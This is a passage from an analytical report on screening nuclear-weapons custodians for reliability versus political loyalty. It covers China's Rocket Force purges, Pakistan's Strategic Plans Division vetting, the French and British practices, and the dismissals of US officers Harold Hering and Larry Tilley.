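Stokes and Kulacki record an attempt to occupy facilities, a commander's threat to seize a base and fears for a train, but neither reports that anyone unauthorized ever got hold of a warhead. Stokes says only that the turmoil could have led to a loss of control. The Stimson Center's statement that China "nearly lost control of its nuclear arsenal" in these years goes further than this evidence.

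Vetting for political loyalty would have done little about any of these. The radicals saw themselves as Mao's most faithful followers, and one of their leaders was his nephew. Political commissars, who were supposed to keep the army loyal, did much to enforce the Cultural Revolution inside it. Once the party had split, loyalty to it no longer determined whose orders a guard should follow.

The same problem arose among China's top leaders in October 1969, when Lin Biao, the defense minister and Mao's chosen successor, put the army on higher alert, apparently without Mao's permission. Mao was furious, and Stokes writes that the move looked like the equivalent of a coup. Better screening of soldiers could not have prevented this, because a reliable soldier would have obeyed an order from the defense minister when a Soviet attack seemed possible.

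### Keeping warheads away from launch crews

China's leaders relied on keeping warheads separate from missile units as well as on loyalty. Until 1979, 22 Base reported to the military's science and technology commission, and the missile force had no control over warheads in peacetime. The base then joined the missile force but stayed apart from the brigades that launch missiles.

By 1969 the army had also begun moving the central store to tunnels in the Qinling Mountains, farther inland. Fear of unrest near the factory may have been one reason. The new site was also farther from the Soviet border at a time when a Soviet strike seemed possible, and the army had identified it as a candidate as early as 1958.

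When Stokes wrote, each of six missile bases kept only a small number of warheads for any length of time. A special regiment moved warheads between the bases and the central store, and crews mounted them on missiles only when readiness was raised, or perhaps for training. A launch crew that turned against its commanders would therefore normally have had no warheads on its missiles.

This protection had drawbacks. The system kept warheads moving by road and rail, where they are easiest to steal or damage. In 1991 the missile force's own analysts complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads, and that few of the engineers responsible for checking the stockpile had ever inspected one.

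Outsiders know far more about the tunnels than about the people in them. Stokes says the custodians had to meet "extraordinarily stringent personnel reliability standards", but he does not describe the tests, the grounds for rejection or the number of people removed. Zhang (2014), in *Securing China's Weapon-Usable Nuclear Materials*, examined the protection of uranium and plutonium, including the rules and the attitudes of Chinese experts, and identified areas of concern. China seems to have managed its warheads separately from its civilian nuclear materials, so good protection of one would not guarantee good protection of the other.

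In March 2026 the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a study of how the Rocket Force manages warheads. The Washington Times (2026), citing the study, reports that the central store still sends out warheads by road and rail, and that the storage headquarters, now called Base 67, is in the city of Baoji.

The stockpile, however, has grown quickly. In a companion article, Erickson (2025) cites Pentagon estimates of just over 200 operational warheads around 2020 and just over 600 in 2024. If the number of custodians had grown in proportion and none had left, about two-thirds of them in 2024 would have had four years' service or less. The real share may be lower, since the same guards can protect more warheads in a tunnel, but rapid growth means screening many new people in a short time.

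China is also developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive. Missiles meant for that purpose would need their warheads already attached, because there would be no time to bring them by train from the mountains. Any crews with such missiles would have access to a complete weapon, so their reliability would matter more than it did when warheads were stored separately.

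### The Rocket Force purges

On July 31, 2023, Xi replaced both the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and its commissar, Xu Zhongbo. The new commander, Wang Houbin, had been deputy commander of the navy (Caixin Global, 2023), and the new commissar, Xu Xisheng, came from the air force. South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief* noted that neither had served in the Rocket Force and that Xi very rarely replaced both leaders of a service at once. Investigators were believed to be holding Li, but Beijing had announced nothing.

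| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Xi replaces the Rocket Force's commander and commissar |
| July 2024 | The party expels Li Yuchao and a former defense minister, Li Shangfu |
| November 2024 | The military's political-work chief, Miao Hua, is under suspension |
| October 2025 | Zhang Shengmin, a Rocket Force general, becomes a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission after his predecessor's expulsion |
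| January 2026 | Beijing announces investigations of Zhang Youxia, Xi's second-in-command on the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff |
| May 2026 | A military court sentences Li Shangfu and another former defense minister, Wei Fenghe |
| August 2026 | Zhang Youxia and Liu lose their seats on the state's version of the commission |
| September 2026 | The party expels both men |

By December 2025, Erickson listed Wang Houbin among the removed officers as well. It is unclear who leads the force now. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*, a weak source, listed the commander's post as vacant. In August 2026, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* reported that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to be filling many senior posts across the armed forces.

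Miao's detention did the most damage to the vetting system. He had directed the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department for seven years, and his duties included recommending senior officers for promotion. The Pentagon's annual report on China, which Erickson quotes, says that he may have taken bribes for these recommendations and that his detention "calls into question the qualifications of any officers he has recommended". If he did sell promotions, an officer's clean file might show only that the officer had paid a bribe.

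Miao was one of several purged officials whose job was to keep commanders honest and loyal. The same report says that Wang Renhua, who headed the Politics and Law Commission, was detained or removed in May 2025, and that the political commissars of three of the four services had also been purged.

The penalties then became harsher. Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026) reported that the court had convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li Shangfu of taking and offering them. Wei had commanded the missile force before he became defense minister. JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026) called the suspended death sentences the heaviest penalties for senior officers since Xi's campaign began. Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*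 (2026) reported that the legislature removed six more generals in June.

By the end of August, the commission had only two active members, down from seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). One was Xi, and the other must have been Zhang Shengmin, who had previously run the discipline inspection body. The following month, the party's Politburo approved the expulsions based on the commission's own reports, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

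### Graft, disloyalty or faction

Corruption is the official explanation for the removals of 2023, and it is probably at least partly true. EurAsian Times' *Corruption 'Puncturing' PLA! Beijing Slams Pentagon Report* quotes a passage in which the Pentagon linked the removals to possible fraud in the building of missile silos. The Rocket Force was expanding fast, which gave contractors and officers access to large sums they could steal. American officials also reported that some silo lids did not work properly. The faulty lids are physical evidence that something had gone wrong, though they do not show who took bribes.

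This explanation fits Li Shangfu particularly well, because he ran the military's weapons procurement before becoming minister. It fits political officers such as Miao less easily, because he did not buy missiles and the suspicion against him concerns promotions.

By 2026 the party was also openly alleging disloyalty. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports the official charge that Zhang Youxia and Liu "formed cliques and factions" and were dishonest with the party, and that their political and economic offenses were intertwined. Observers had raised the issue of loyalty earlier. The Japan Times (2023) interpreted that year's change of leaders as an attempt to install people Xi could trust as well as to disrupt corruption.

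But a charge of disloyalty is hard to assess from outside. It could refer to a plot, a refusal to carry out a policy, or merely having friends Xi had come to distrust. The party has published no evidence that would show which of these it meant.

Others see a struggle between factions. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Purges* (2025) describes Miao as the second most important member of a "Fujian faction", officers with ties to the province where Xi spent much of his early career. It suggests that one naval commander may have fallen because of his connection to Miao. But Xi had worked with Miao in Fujian and promoted him to admiral in 2015, so Miao's removal was not simply a ruler purging his rivals' followers. Zhang Youxia might have benefited from the faction's fall, but he was widely seen as Xi's closest military ally, and he fell little more than a year later.

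These explanations can all be partly right. Where many officers have taken bribes, the party can find a true charge against almost anyone it wants to remove, and it may choose whom to investigate first for political reasons.

### Failed vetting, late detection or new standards

Li Yuchao had served for more than 40 years when he became commander of the Rocket Force in January 2022. In The China Project's *The Significance of Xi Jinping's Shake-Up in China's Rocket Force Leadership*, the analyst Joel Wuthnow describes his career as entirely conventional, with a base command and a term as the force's chief of staff. Party committees and political officers had therefore judged him fit many times before he lost the command, eighteen months after taking it.

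If he was already corrupt when he took command, the officials who vetted him either missed it or tolerated it. If he became corrupt afterward, their earlier judgments may have been sound, and he was caught fairly quickly. The dates of his offenses would largely settle this, but the party has not published a detailed account of them.

Wang Houbin's case points more clearly to a failure of selection. He came from outside the disgraced service, at a time when Xi had every reason to examine his record closely, yet he lost the post within about two and a half years. Miao was still the military's political-work chief when Wang was chosen, so the check on Wang presumably depended in part on a man the party later found unfit. Bringing in an outsider breaks up a corrupt circle inside one service, but it helps little if the same people select officers for every service.

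Investigators did eventually reach the highest ranks, including Xi's own associates, which is evidence that the system can detect misconduct. The Pentagon thought the investigation had probably also led the Rocket Force to repair its silos, which would have made the missiles in them more ready for use. But detection was slow. Wei became a full general in 2012 and later served as defense minister, and the court did not sentence him until 2026.

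The removal rate is also high. By the Pentagon's count, eight of the 42 military members the party chose for its Central Committee in October 2022 (19 percent) had already lost their posts or come under investigation. Even if that took two and a half years, the annual rate is about twice the PRP's average of 4 percent. Most people in the PRP were far more junior, and drug use was the most common reason for removing them. Generals who have passed decades of selection should need removing less often than young airmen, unless the selection was poor or the standard changed afterward.

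Standards may well have changed. Xi began his campaign in 2012, when many of these officers were already well into their careers, and gifts or payments that their superiors once overlooked could later have become grounds for expulsion. Yet Yang (2023), in *The PLA Rocket Force Gets New Leadership*, took the 2023 changes as a sign that serious discipline problems had survived a decade of the campaign. By then Li and Wang had both received important promotions under Xi's own rules, so stricter standards can't fully explain their cases.

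None of the published charges against these men involves stealing a warhead or preparing an unauthorized launch. The purges are evidence about how the party selects generals, but they provide little evidence about the soldiers in the tunnels at Baoji, whose removals China does not report. They could still affect those soldiers. The Pentagon's report says that the removals have made China's leaders less confident in their commanders, and mentions accounts of new recruits questioning whether the army is absolutely loyal to the party. An officer who has seen people brought down by their ties to a disgraced patron also has reason to avoid vouching for anyone, and to think carefully before reporting a superior who might keep his post.

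## Pakistan's central secretariat and arrangements in other states

Pakistan gives most of its custodial vetting to a single military office, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD). The SPD is the secretariat of the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and commanders, chaired by the prime minister, that sets nuclear policy. The SPD manages and guards the weapons complex and screens the people who work there, jobs that the Soviet Union split among rival services.

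Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) from its founding in 1999 until the end of 2013. In the early decades of Pakistan's nuclear program, managers had no authority to question the motives of its scientists, and one of them, A. Q. Khan, used that freedom to run a nuclear smuggling network. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once directed arms control at the SPD, writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that the present vetting began in the years after September 11, 2001.

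### The people and the checks

Kidwai has estimated that about 70,000 people work in Pakistan's nuclear complex, including 7,000 to 8,000 scientists. About 2,000 of these have what he calls "critical knowledge". *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary, 2010) reports these figures and gives the fullest outline of the screening. The SPD conducts the screening with Inter-Services Intelligence, Military Intelligence and the Intelligence Bureau. They look into a person's friends, family, way of life and political views. They repeat the checks every two years, and sometimes at random.

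Feroz Khan gives a different timetable, with clearance reviews every year, half-year or quarter. Both timetables could be right if short reviews fill the gaps between full screenings, or if the most sensitive posts get the most frequent reviews, but neither man explains the difference. Counterintelligence teams also watch the sites daily, and the SPD tracks officials' movements.

How thorough the screening can be depends heavily on how many of the 70,000 people go through the full process. Screening all of them every two years would mean about 135 cases every working day, which would leave little time for each. Screening only the 2,000 with critical knowledge would mean about four a day. Using three agencies adds little if they all rely on the same police file or talk to the same neighbor.

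Clary also reports that, as of 2002, only 5 percent of lower-level military personnel apparently passed. A low pass rate alone does not show that screening works, because a lottery that admitted one candidate in 20 would have the same rate and leave the share of dangerous people unchanged. The figure would be more informative if the SPD had explained why it rejected the other 95 percent. For some years the screening also did not cover the people at the top of each organization. The SPD seems to have corrected this after A. Q. Khan's network was exposed.

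Pakistan uses the names of the two American programs, but sources disagree about which one covers the military and which covers civilians. Feroz Khan says that the Personnel Reliability Program covers the military and the Human Reliability Program covers civilians. Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016), in *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, reverse the two. Khan's version is more likely to be right, since he worked at the SPD and Clary lists the programs in the same order. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because Khan describes the two programs as identical.

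### Telling the extreme from the devout

Pakistan has to screen its nuclear personnel for religious fundamentalism, a danger American officials had no method for detecting when their Russian counterparts asked about it. Feroz Khan told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that the country's vetting system could tell a "fundo", or fundamentalist, from someone who was "simply pious". Hoodbhoy and Mian, two physicists who have long criticized the weapons program, doubt that any set of questions can do this.

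They report hearing that applicants to nuclear institutions have to give:

- their sect within Sunni Islam, with Shias left to an "any other" column;
- the name of their spiritual guide, if they have one;
- the mosque where they pray on Fridays, and its prayer leader;
- how many times a day they pray;
- whether they belong to a religious party.

Asking how often someone prays would be almost useless, because a peaceful and very devout person gives the same answer as a violent one. The names are more useful, since investigators can visit the mosque and find out what its prayer leader preaches, but someone who joined the program to betray it could attend a moderate mosque. The column for Shias is cruder, much like the Soviet preference for Russians, and would not stop a Sunni extremist.

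The SPD has described only one removal, that of an employee who handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative Islamic party and pressed colleagues to join him at rallies at a mosque. He had broken no law, but the SPD judged his behavior too disturbing and dismissed him. Officials acted on what people had seen him do and did not have to guess at his beliefs, but the case also shows how easily such vetting can become a test of political opinions. Hoodbhoy and Mian add that long beards and other signs of piety have become common in the nuclear institutions, which makes an extremist harder to identify.

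Hoodbhoy had already answered Feroz Khan in a 2008 letter published by the Arms Control Association. If the system could recognize extremists, he wrote, Pakistan would not have suffered so many suicide bombings. This argument goes too far, because the SPD screens nuclear workers, not the whole population.

The checks on psychology and money are even harder to judge. Hoodbhoy and Mian say the SPD monitors both, but no public account describes the psychological tests or how much debt would count against someone.

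Employees who lose their posts may have some recourse. Malik (2016) reported in *Workers' rights* that the Supreme Court had allowed staff of the strategic organizations to take disputes over their service rules to court. Senator Farhatullah Babar, quoted in The Express Tribune, proposed a special tribunal for them, but the idea won little support. Parliament then changed the governing law with the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act* (2016), so the ruling may no longer apply.

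### How much rests on officials' word

The information about the timetable, the three agencies' role and the size of the workforce all comes from Kidwai, his former deputies or people they briefed. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan's weapons were "safe, secure and under complete institutional and professional control". Feroz Khan is more candid, conceding that such a system's effectiveness is hard to measure, that human motives are unpredictable, and that only a mishap or a near miss really tests the system. He also says that national security prevents the SPD from publishing its results.

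American praise for Pakistan's nuclear controls is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman said he felt reassured about the arsenal, but the SPD had just briefed him. Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, also expressed confidence in the controls. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, however, the US director of national intelligence listed the security of Pakistan's weapons among the most critical gaps in American knowledge. That gap remained even though the United States had spent about $100 million on equipment and training for Pakistani nuclear security.

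There is evidence of insider threats in Pakistan's wider armed forces. Air force and army officers tried twice to kill President Pervez Musharraf in 2003. After gunmen attacked the Mehran naval base in Karachi in 2011, naval officials told a parliamentary committee that insiders had been involved. In 2012 a court-martial convicted Brigadier Ali Khan and four other officers of having ties to Hizb-ut-Tahrir, a radical group that wants a global caliphate. Khan came from a family with three generations of military service and reportedly had a strong professional record, so a background check might well have counted in his favor.

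Hoodbhoy and Mian connect these cases to the SPD through Kidwai's remark that it "is not an island" but part of the larger military. The connection is loose, because they don't place any of these men in the SPD, and they acknowledge that nobody has reported an attack aimed at seizing a Pakistani nuclear weapon. But the cases do show that the SPD recruits from an army whose ordinary screening let some extremists rise high. Hoodbhoy and Mian also point out that outsiders can't tell how the SPD chooses the officers who make clearance decisions.

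Other controls reduce the harm that one bad decision could do. In peacetime, Pakistan keeps warheads apart from missiles and aircraft. Feroz Khan says any work on a weapon requires two people, or in some cases three. Clary suggests the three might be the launch team's commander, an SPD representative and a technician from the scientific organizations, in which case a plot would need people from three different bodies.

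### The scientist who had already left

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood pioneered uranium enrichment in Pakistan and later became director for nuclear power at its Atomic Energy Commission. Tahir (2009), a blog account of the case, reports that the commission demoted him for supporting militant Islamic groups and opposing Pakistan's arms control policy. He resigned in 1999 and founded a relief charity, which he used as a front to help the Taliban. In the summer of 2001, he and Abdul Majeed, a nuclear fuels expert who had retired in 2000, reportedly met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan.

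His employer had noticed what a vetting officer would look for. Demoting him limited what he could do at work, but he kept everything he knew, and after he resigned no supervisor was watching him. The American PRP also stops monitoring people once they leave.

The meeting shows why Pakistan's reliability programs need to cover people who have left. It took place before those programs were set up, so it isn't evidence of whether they work. Hoodbhoy and Mian say that intelligence agencies now monitor scientists after retirement, but they don't say how or for how long.

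If the 2,000 people with critical knowledge stay for 25 years on average, about 80 retire each year. If each then lives another 20 years, the agencies will eventually have about 1,600 retirees to watch. Retirees no longer have colleagues on the site who might notice a change in them, and the SPD can't threaten to remove them from their posts.

### The army chief's new command

Pakistan's 27th Constitutional Amendment, adopted in November 2025, abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created the posts of chief of defence forces and commander of the National Strategic Command (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, became the first chief of defence forces in December.

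| | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the National Command Authority | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Senior joint post in the armed forces | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee | Chief of defence forces, who is also army chief |
| Commander over strategic forces | A separate strategic command in each service | New post of commander of the National Strategic Command |
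| Who recommends that commander | No such post | Army chief |

According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), Munir gained full command over the SPD. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* reserved the new strategic post for army generals and barred courts from questioning the appointment. The holder is exempt from the usual rules on a general's retirement and removal.

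Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave the post to General Aamer Raza in July 2026. The Quint notes that Raza had never served in the SPD or in the army's own strategic forces command. As an outsider, he may notice habits that the SPD's staff overlook, but at first he will depend on them to tell him whether the vetting works.

Pakistan's 2026 changes to its nuclear command do not formally alter the vetting. The National Assembly's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* replaces the old chairman with the army chief and adds the strategic commander as a member, but does not mention screening. News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026) reported that the Senate passed it on August 20, along with a bill on the new command structure. Nukta reported that the prime minister still chairs the Authority.

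The indirect effect could be larger. In 2010 Clary thought the SPD could keep political parties from placing their favorites in the nuclear program because the military was strong enough to resist civilians. That strength doesn't protect against pressure from inside the army. An SPD officer who doubts one of the army chief's favorites now works under the chief's full command. Munir also has wide new powers over military careers, according to *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* (Pramanick, 2026). There is no public evidence that he has interfered in a vetting decision, but an officer who expected him to might approve the chief's favorites without being told to.

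### France and Britain

France screened its nuclear personnel more closely than Britain did during the Cold War. Abrams reported in 1991 that French nuclear personnel had to pass a security investigation, a physical examination and a written psychological test, and that the military re-examined them twice a year. Launch officers for land-based missiles were volunteers with good records and at least four years' experience. Britain screened personnel for nuclear duty using only its normal checks of fitness for military service.

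British weapons also had no coded locks, while French ones apparently did, so Britain depended more on its crews even though it examined them less. This may have been complacency, or British commanders may have trusted their long acquaintance with the crews more than tests. Abrams gives no removal figures for either country, so we can't tell whether the French examinations found problems that the British missed.

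His account is also old. France gave up its land-based missiles in 1996, and since 1998 Britain has kept nuclear weapons only on submarines, so neither description is a reliable guide to current practice.

### Algeria, April 1961

French custodians had already faced a problem that no medical examination could solve when a military revolt broke out in Algeria, where France was preparing a nuclear test. On the night of April 21, 1961, four retired generals led the revolt in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had no operational nuclear weapons yet, but it exploded a test device at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on April 25, as the revolt was collapsing.

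For those few days, two sets of commanders claimed the right to give orders in the territory where the device was under guard. Two of the rebel leaders, Maurice Challe and Raoul Salan, had commanded all French forces in Algeria, and they believed that they were the ones being loyal to France. Paris could not have predicted which side a guard would take by checking for drink, debt or mental illness, and a check for patriotism might have favored the rebels.

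On April 23 de Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade the soldiers to carry out any of the generals' orders. Many conscripts heard him on their own transistor radios, so their officers could not keep the message from them. At Reggane, the explosion left no device for anyone to seize.

Pakistan's custodians faced a different version of this choice in October 1999, when Musharraf, then army chief, overthrew the elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and the military was still negotiating who would sit on the National Command Authority. The army stayed united behind Musharraf, so custodians did not have to choose between generals as the French had, but following the normal chain of command now meant obeying the man who had removed the lawful head of government.

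## Selecting for reliability and selecting for political loyalty

Vetters may select custodians for competence, sound judgment (which includes noticing when something is wrong), obedience to lawful procedure, or attachment to a ruler. The first three contribute to reliability, while the last is political loyalty. Whether custodians who obey their usual commanders during a coup are good custodians depends on which of these qualities their vetters wanted.

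On an ordinary shift, an officer who respects the rules and an officer who is personally loyal to the president behave the same way, so a supervisor can't tell them apart by watching them work. The difference matters in rare situations, such as when a president sends a correctly coded order to attack a political rival's headquarters, or when two people each claim to be president after a contested election.

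| Officer's main quality | Response to the unlawful order | Response to the rival presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could carry it out well, but may or may not be willing | Could serve either one well |
| Sound judgment | Probably notices that the target makes no sense, and asks | Probably waits for more information |
| Obedience to lawful procedure | Refuses if the rules show her that the order is unlawful | Obeys whoever the law of succession names |
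| Attachment to a ruler | Complies | Obeys her patron, whatever the law says |

An officer can follow launch procedure perfectly and still carry out an unlawful order. The procedure tests whether an order is authentic, meaning that it comes from someone entitled to send it, but not whether it is lawful. To refuse the order to attack the rival's headquarters, she also needs judgment and enough information to use it.

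The law does not always give an operator clear grounds to refuse an order. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has argued that a presidential order to use nuclear weapons would be lawful because domestic law does not limit the president's power to use such force. It treats an order for commandos to kill a domestic rival as unlawful. For cases between these extremes, Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025) describes legal confusion over what happens when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home in ways that might violate the public's constitutional liberties.

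Selecting soldiers for loyalty gives little assurance when they have several people to be loyal to, as a succession crisis in Syria shows. President Hafez al-Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the Defense Companies, wanted to replace him. Asad had set up these four brigades to guard against coups. He brought other trusted units into Damascus, and the two sides confronted each other there in February and March 1984. According to *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), the religious leaders of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat gave way only after meeting his brother face to face.

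Asad had chosen the commanders on both sides through personal ties. Those ties had protected him from the regular army, but when he, his brother and the troops' religious leaders disagreed, they drew the troops toward different leaders. If the soldiers had respected a rule of succession, they would all have had the same leader to follow.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force helicopter pilot who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to become a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on launch crews. But when an instructor discussed a preemptive strike, Hering noticed that the course covered no checks on the president. At the end of class, he asked about them, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

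In the Radiolab episode *Nukes* (2017), Hering read from his letter. He had written that he might someday have to launch weapons because of "an invalid, unlawful order", and asked how he could be sure he was taking part in a justifiable act. He said he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", since he would have to place blind faith in one man's judgment. That man was Richard Nixon, whose drinking and behavior under the pressure of Watergate worried some of the people around him.

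The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. Superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders. He asked for another assignment. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, ended his flight status, revoked his security clearance and permanently disqualified him under its reliability program. It forced him to retire in 1975, after he exhausted his appeals, and he became a truck driver.

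One reason the Air Force gave at Hering's board of inquiry was that the lawfulness of a launch order was beyond his "need to know". General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, later wrote that he had examined the record and found Hering's promises unreliable. By Dougherty's account, Hering repeatedly said he would turn his key but added a condition each time, such as being convinced that a launch was legal or morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that he had never said this. The passages he read from his letter fit his version better, but they can't show what he said at the hearings.

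The main argument for the Air Force's position is that deterrence weakens if an enemy thinks American crews might stop to debate an order. Crews also have very little time and almost no information about why the president has decided to launch. If each officer had to be convinced that the launch was justified, many could not decide before incoming missiles arrived.

Hering replied that he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being". He argued that his oath required him to carry out lawful orders, and that he could not know when he turned the key whether he was keeping that oath. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) adds the broader criticism that the military had elaborate ways to authenticate an order but no way to check the sanity of the president who gave it. Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying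 out any unusual order from the president.

Schlesinger's reported instruction suggests that Hering's worry was reasonable, but the instruction had no clear legal force. William Perry, defense secretary under President Bill Clinton, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand a president's decision to launch. The president may ask for advice and ignore it, and does not need the defense secretary's agreement. Hering assumed there must be a check on that decision, and the accurate answer to him would have been that there was none.

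The Air Force had a fair case for keeping Hering off a missile crew if it honestly doubted that he would launch, but a much weaker case for ending his career. His question was about the design of the system, and removing him did not answer it. Hering later said that he may not have been a good match for the job, but that he would ask the question again.

### Can the PRP exclude conscientious doubters?

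The PRP's allegiance criterion refers to the United States, not to the president, so it does not have to exclude an officer who questions a president's orders. The attitude criterion is vaguer, and the case of Captain Larry Tilley shows how officials could use it against an officer with moral doubts. Tilley served four years on a Titan missile crew in the 1960s and later had an excellent record. In 1980 the Air Force chose him for missile training, though he had not volunteered.

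In early January 1981, Tilley said he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. At a briefing on January 5, he learned that an unprovoked first strike would violate American policy, and he then told an interviewer that he could turn the key in response to a valid order. The interviewer recommended that he continue. The Air Force still suspended his training three days later and soon decertified him permanently, saying that he insisted on knowing the circumstances of a launch and agreeing with it. None of the interview reports recorded such a demand.

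A board then voted to discharge him, citing, among other things, a "defective attitude" toward the use of nuclear missiles. The US Claims Court (1989) found the discharge unlawful because the Air Force's own PRP regulation forbade punishing someone merely for losing certification. But the court said that an officer who attaches personal conditions to an authentic order does not belong in a missile silo, and it left the Air Force free to decide who met that standard, even if the officer had since tried to resolve the doubts.

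The court accepted that the PRP may exclude conscientious doubters. But the ruling also shows why punishing them defeats the program's purpose. The court reasoned that if the self-reporting that the regulation required ends a career, officers who want to stay will keep their doubts to themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 trainees have serious doubts. If the Air Force reassigns anyone who admits to doubts, half of the 20 might speak up, leaving 10 doubters among 90 trainees, or 11 percent. If it discharges them, perhaps only two speak up, leaving 18 among 98, or 18 percent. The harsher policy produces a less predictable crew and selects for people who hide things from their superiors, which makes them worse custodians.

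An Air Force official defended Tilley's discharge by noting that the service had separated 49 missile officers over moral objections in fiscal years 1979 to 1985, far fewer than the roughly 33,600 decertifications Abrams counted across the whole program in about the same period. But the 49 do not include doubters who stayed silent or whom the Air Force reassigned. A lieutenant colonel testified for Tilley that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training, so silent doubters may have outnumbered those who spoke up.

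Officers can also have different kinds of doubts. An officer who would never launch can't do the job, and excluding her is no more political than excluding a pilot who won't fly. An officer who wants assurance that an order is lawful shares the program's stated aim of preventing unauthorized use. The attitude criterion does not distinguish between these two officers, so the result depends on how the certifying official interprets it.

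### Why a fearful ruler may choose a weaker aide

The Air Force wanted predictable crews and had no reason to want incompetent ones, but a ruler who fears betrayal sometimes prefers incompetent subordinates. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a paper in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. Gehlbach, a political scientist who is working on a newer model, credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

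Their model has a ruler, an aide called the vizier, and an enemy who wants to overthrow the ruler. The ruler chooses how competent an aide to hire. The enemy, who may be strong or weak, offers the aide a reward for joining the plot. The aide then decides whether to betray the ruler, knowing that he will gain if the plot succeeds and suffer if it fails. Aides in this model are not loyal by nature, but stay loyal when they expect betrayal to leave them worse off.

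A competent aide is better at judging the enemy's strength, which is useful to the ruler as long as the aide stays loyal. The same skill also helps the aide judge when treason is worth the risk. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 30 percent of plots are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time if the aide joins, while the others succeed 10 percent of the time if he joins. Plots always fail without the aide, who will join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 50 percent.

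A shrewd aide recognizes the strong plots and joins them, so the ruler falls in 24 percent of all plots. A dull aide can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he assumes each has the average 31 percent chance of success. He never joins at those odds, and the ruler never falls.

Whether the ruler should hire the dull aide depends on how likely a plot is. If the chance of a plot is 2 percent, the shrewd aide adds only about 0.5 percentage points to the ruler's risk, which the ruler may accept in return for good advice. If the chance is 50 percent, the shrewd aide adds 12 points. Insecure rulers therefore have more reason to choose dull aides.

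Sonin later called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts. The model's conclusion also depends on defining competence as the ability to judge whether a plot will succeed, the skill that makes the vizier dangerous. A launch technician can be excellent at maintaining missiles without that ability, so the model applies better to a ruler's senior commanders and security chiefs than to an ordinary crew.

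Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) offers another explanation. In its model, a subordinate weighs his prospects elsewhere when choosing how loyal to be, and his loyalty affects the ruler's chance of survival. A capable person may do well under the next ruler, while someone who owes everything to the present one has more to lose. This could apply to a crew, since a technician whom any government would need has less reason to protect a particular leader.

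### Coup-proofing and its military costs

Coup-proofing extends the same fear to the armed forces. Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, defines it as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and found five common elements:

- filling the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion;
- building a second armed force alongside the regular army;
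- running several security agencies that watch the military and each other;
- encouraging technical expertise in the regular army;
- finding enough money to pay for all of this.

The inclusion of expertise suggests that loyalty does not always come at the expense of skill. Quinlivan explains that trained officers understand how much force they would need to defeat the ruler's guards, and so see that they must recruit more units and plan in more detail. Each additional conversation gives the security agencies another chance to discover the plot. This fits the logic of the vizier model, in which better knowledge of the odds tempts an aide when a plot is likely to succeed. The same knowledge discourages officers who face well-armed guards.

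Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Asad took power in the last one and was still president when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. His methods probably helped him stay in power, though coups were also becoming less common in leading Arab states for other reasons, including the poor record of military governments. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less frequent but rulers still faced a high risk of one. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best preventive measures depend on whether the plotters are elite or lower-ranking officers.

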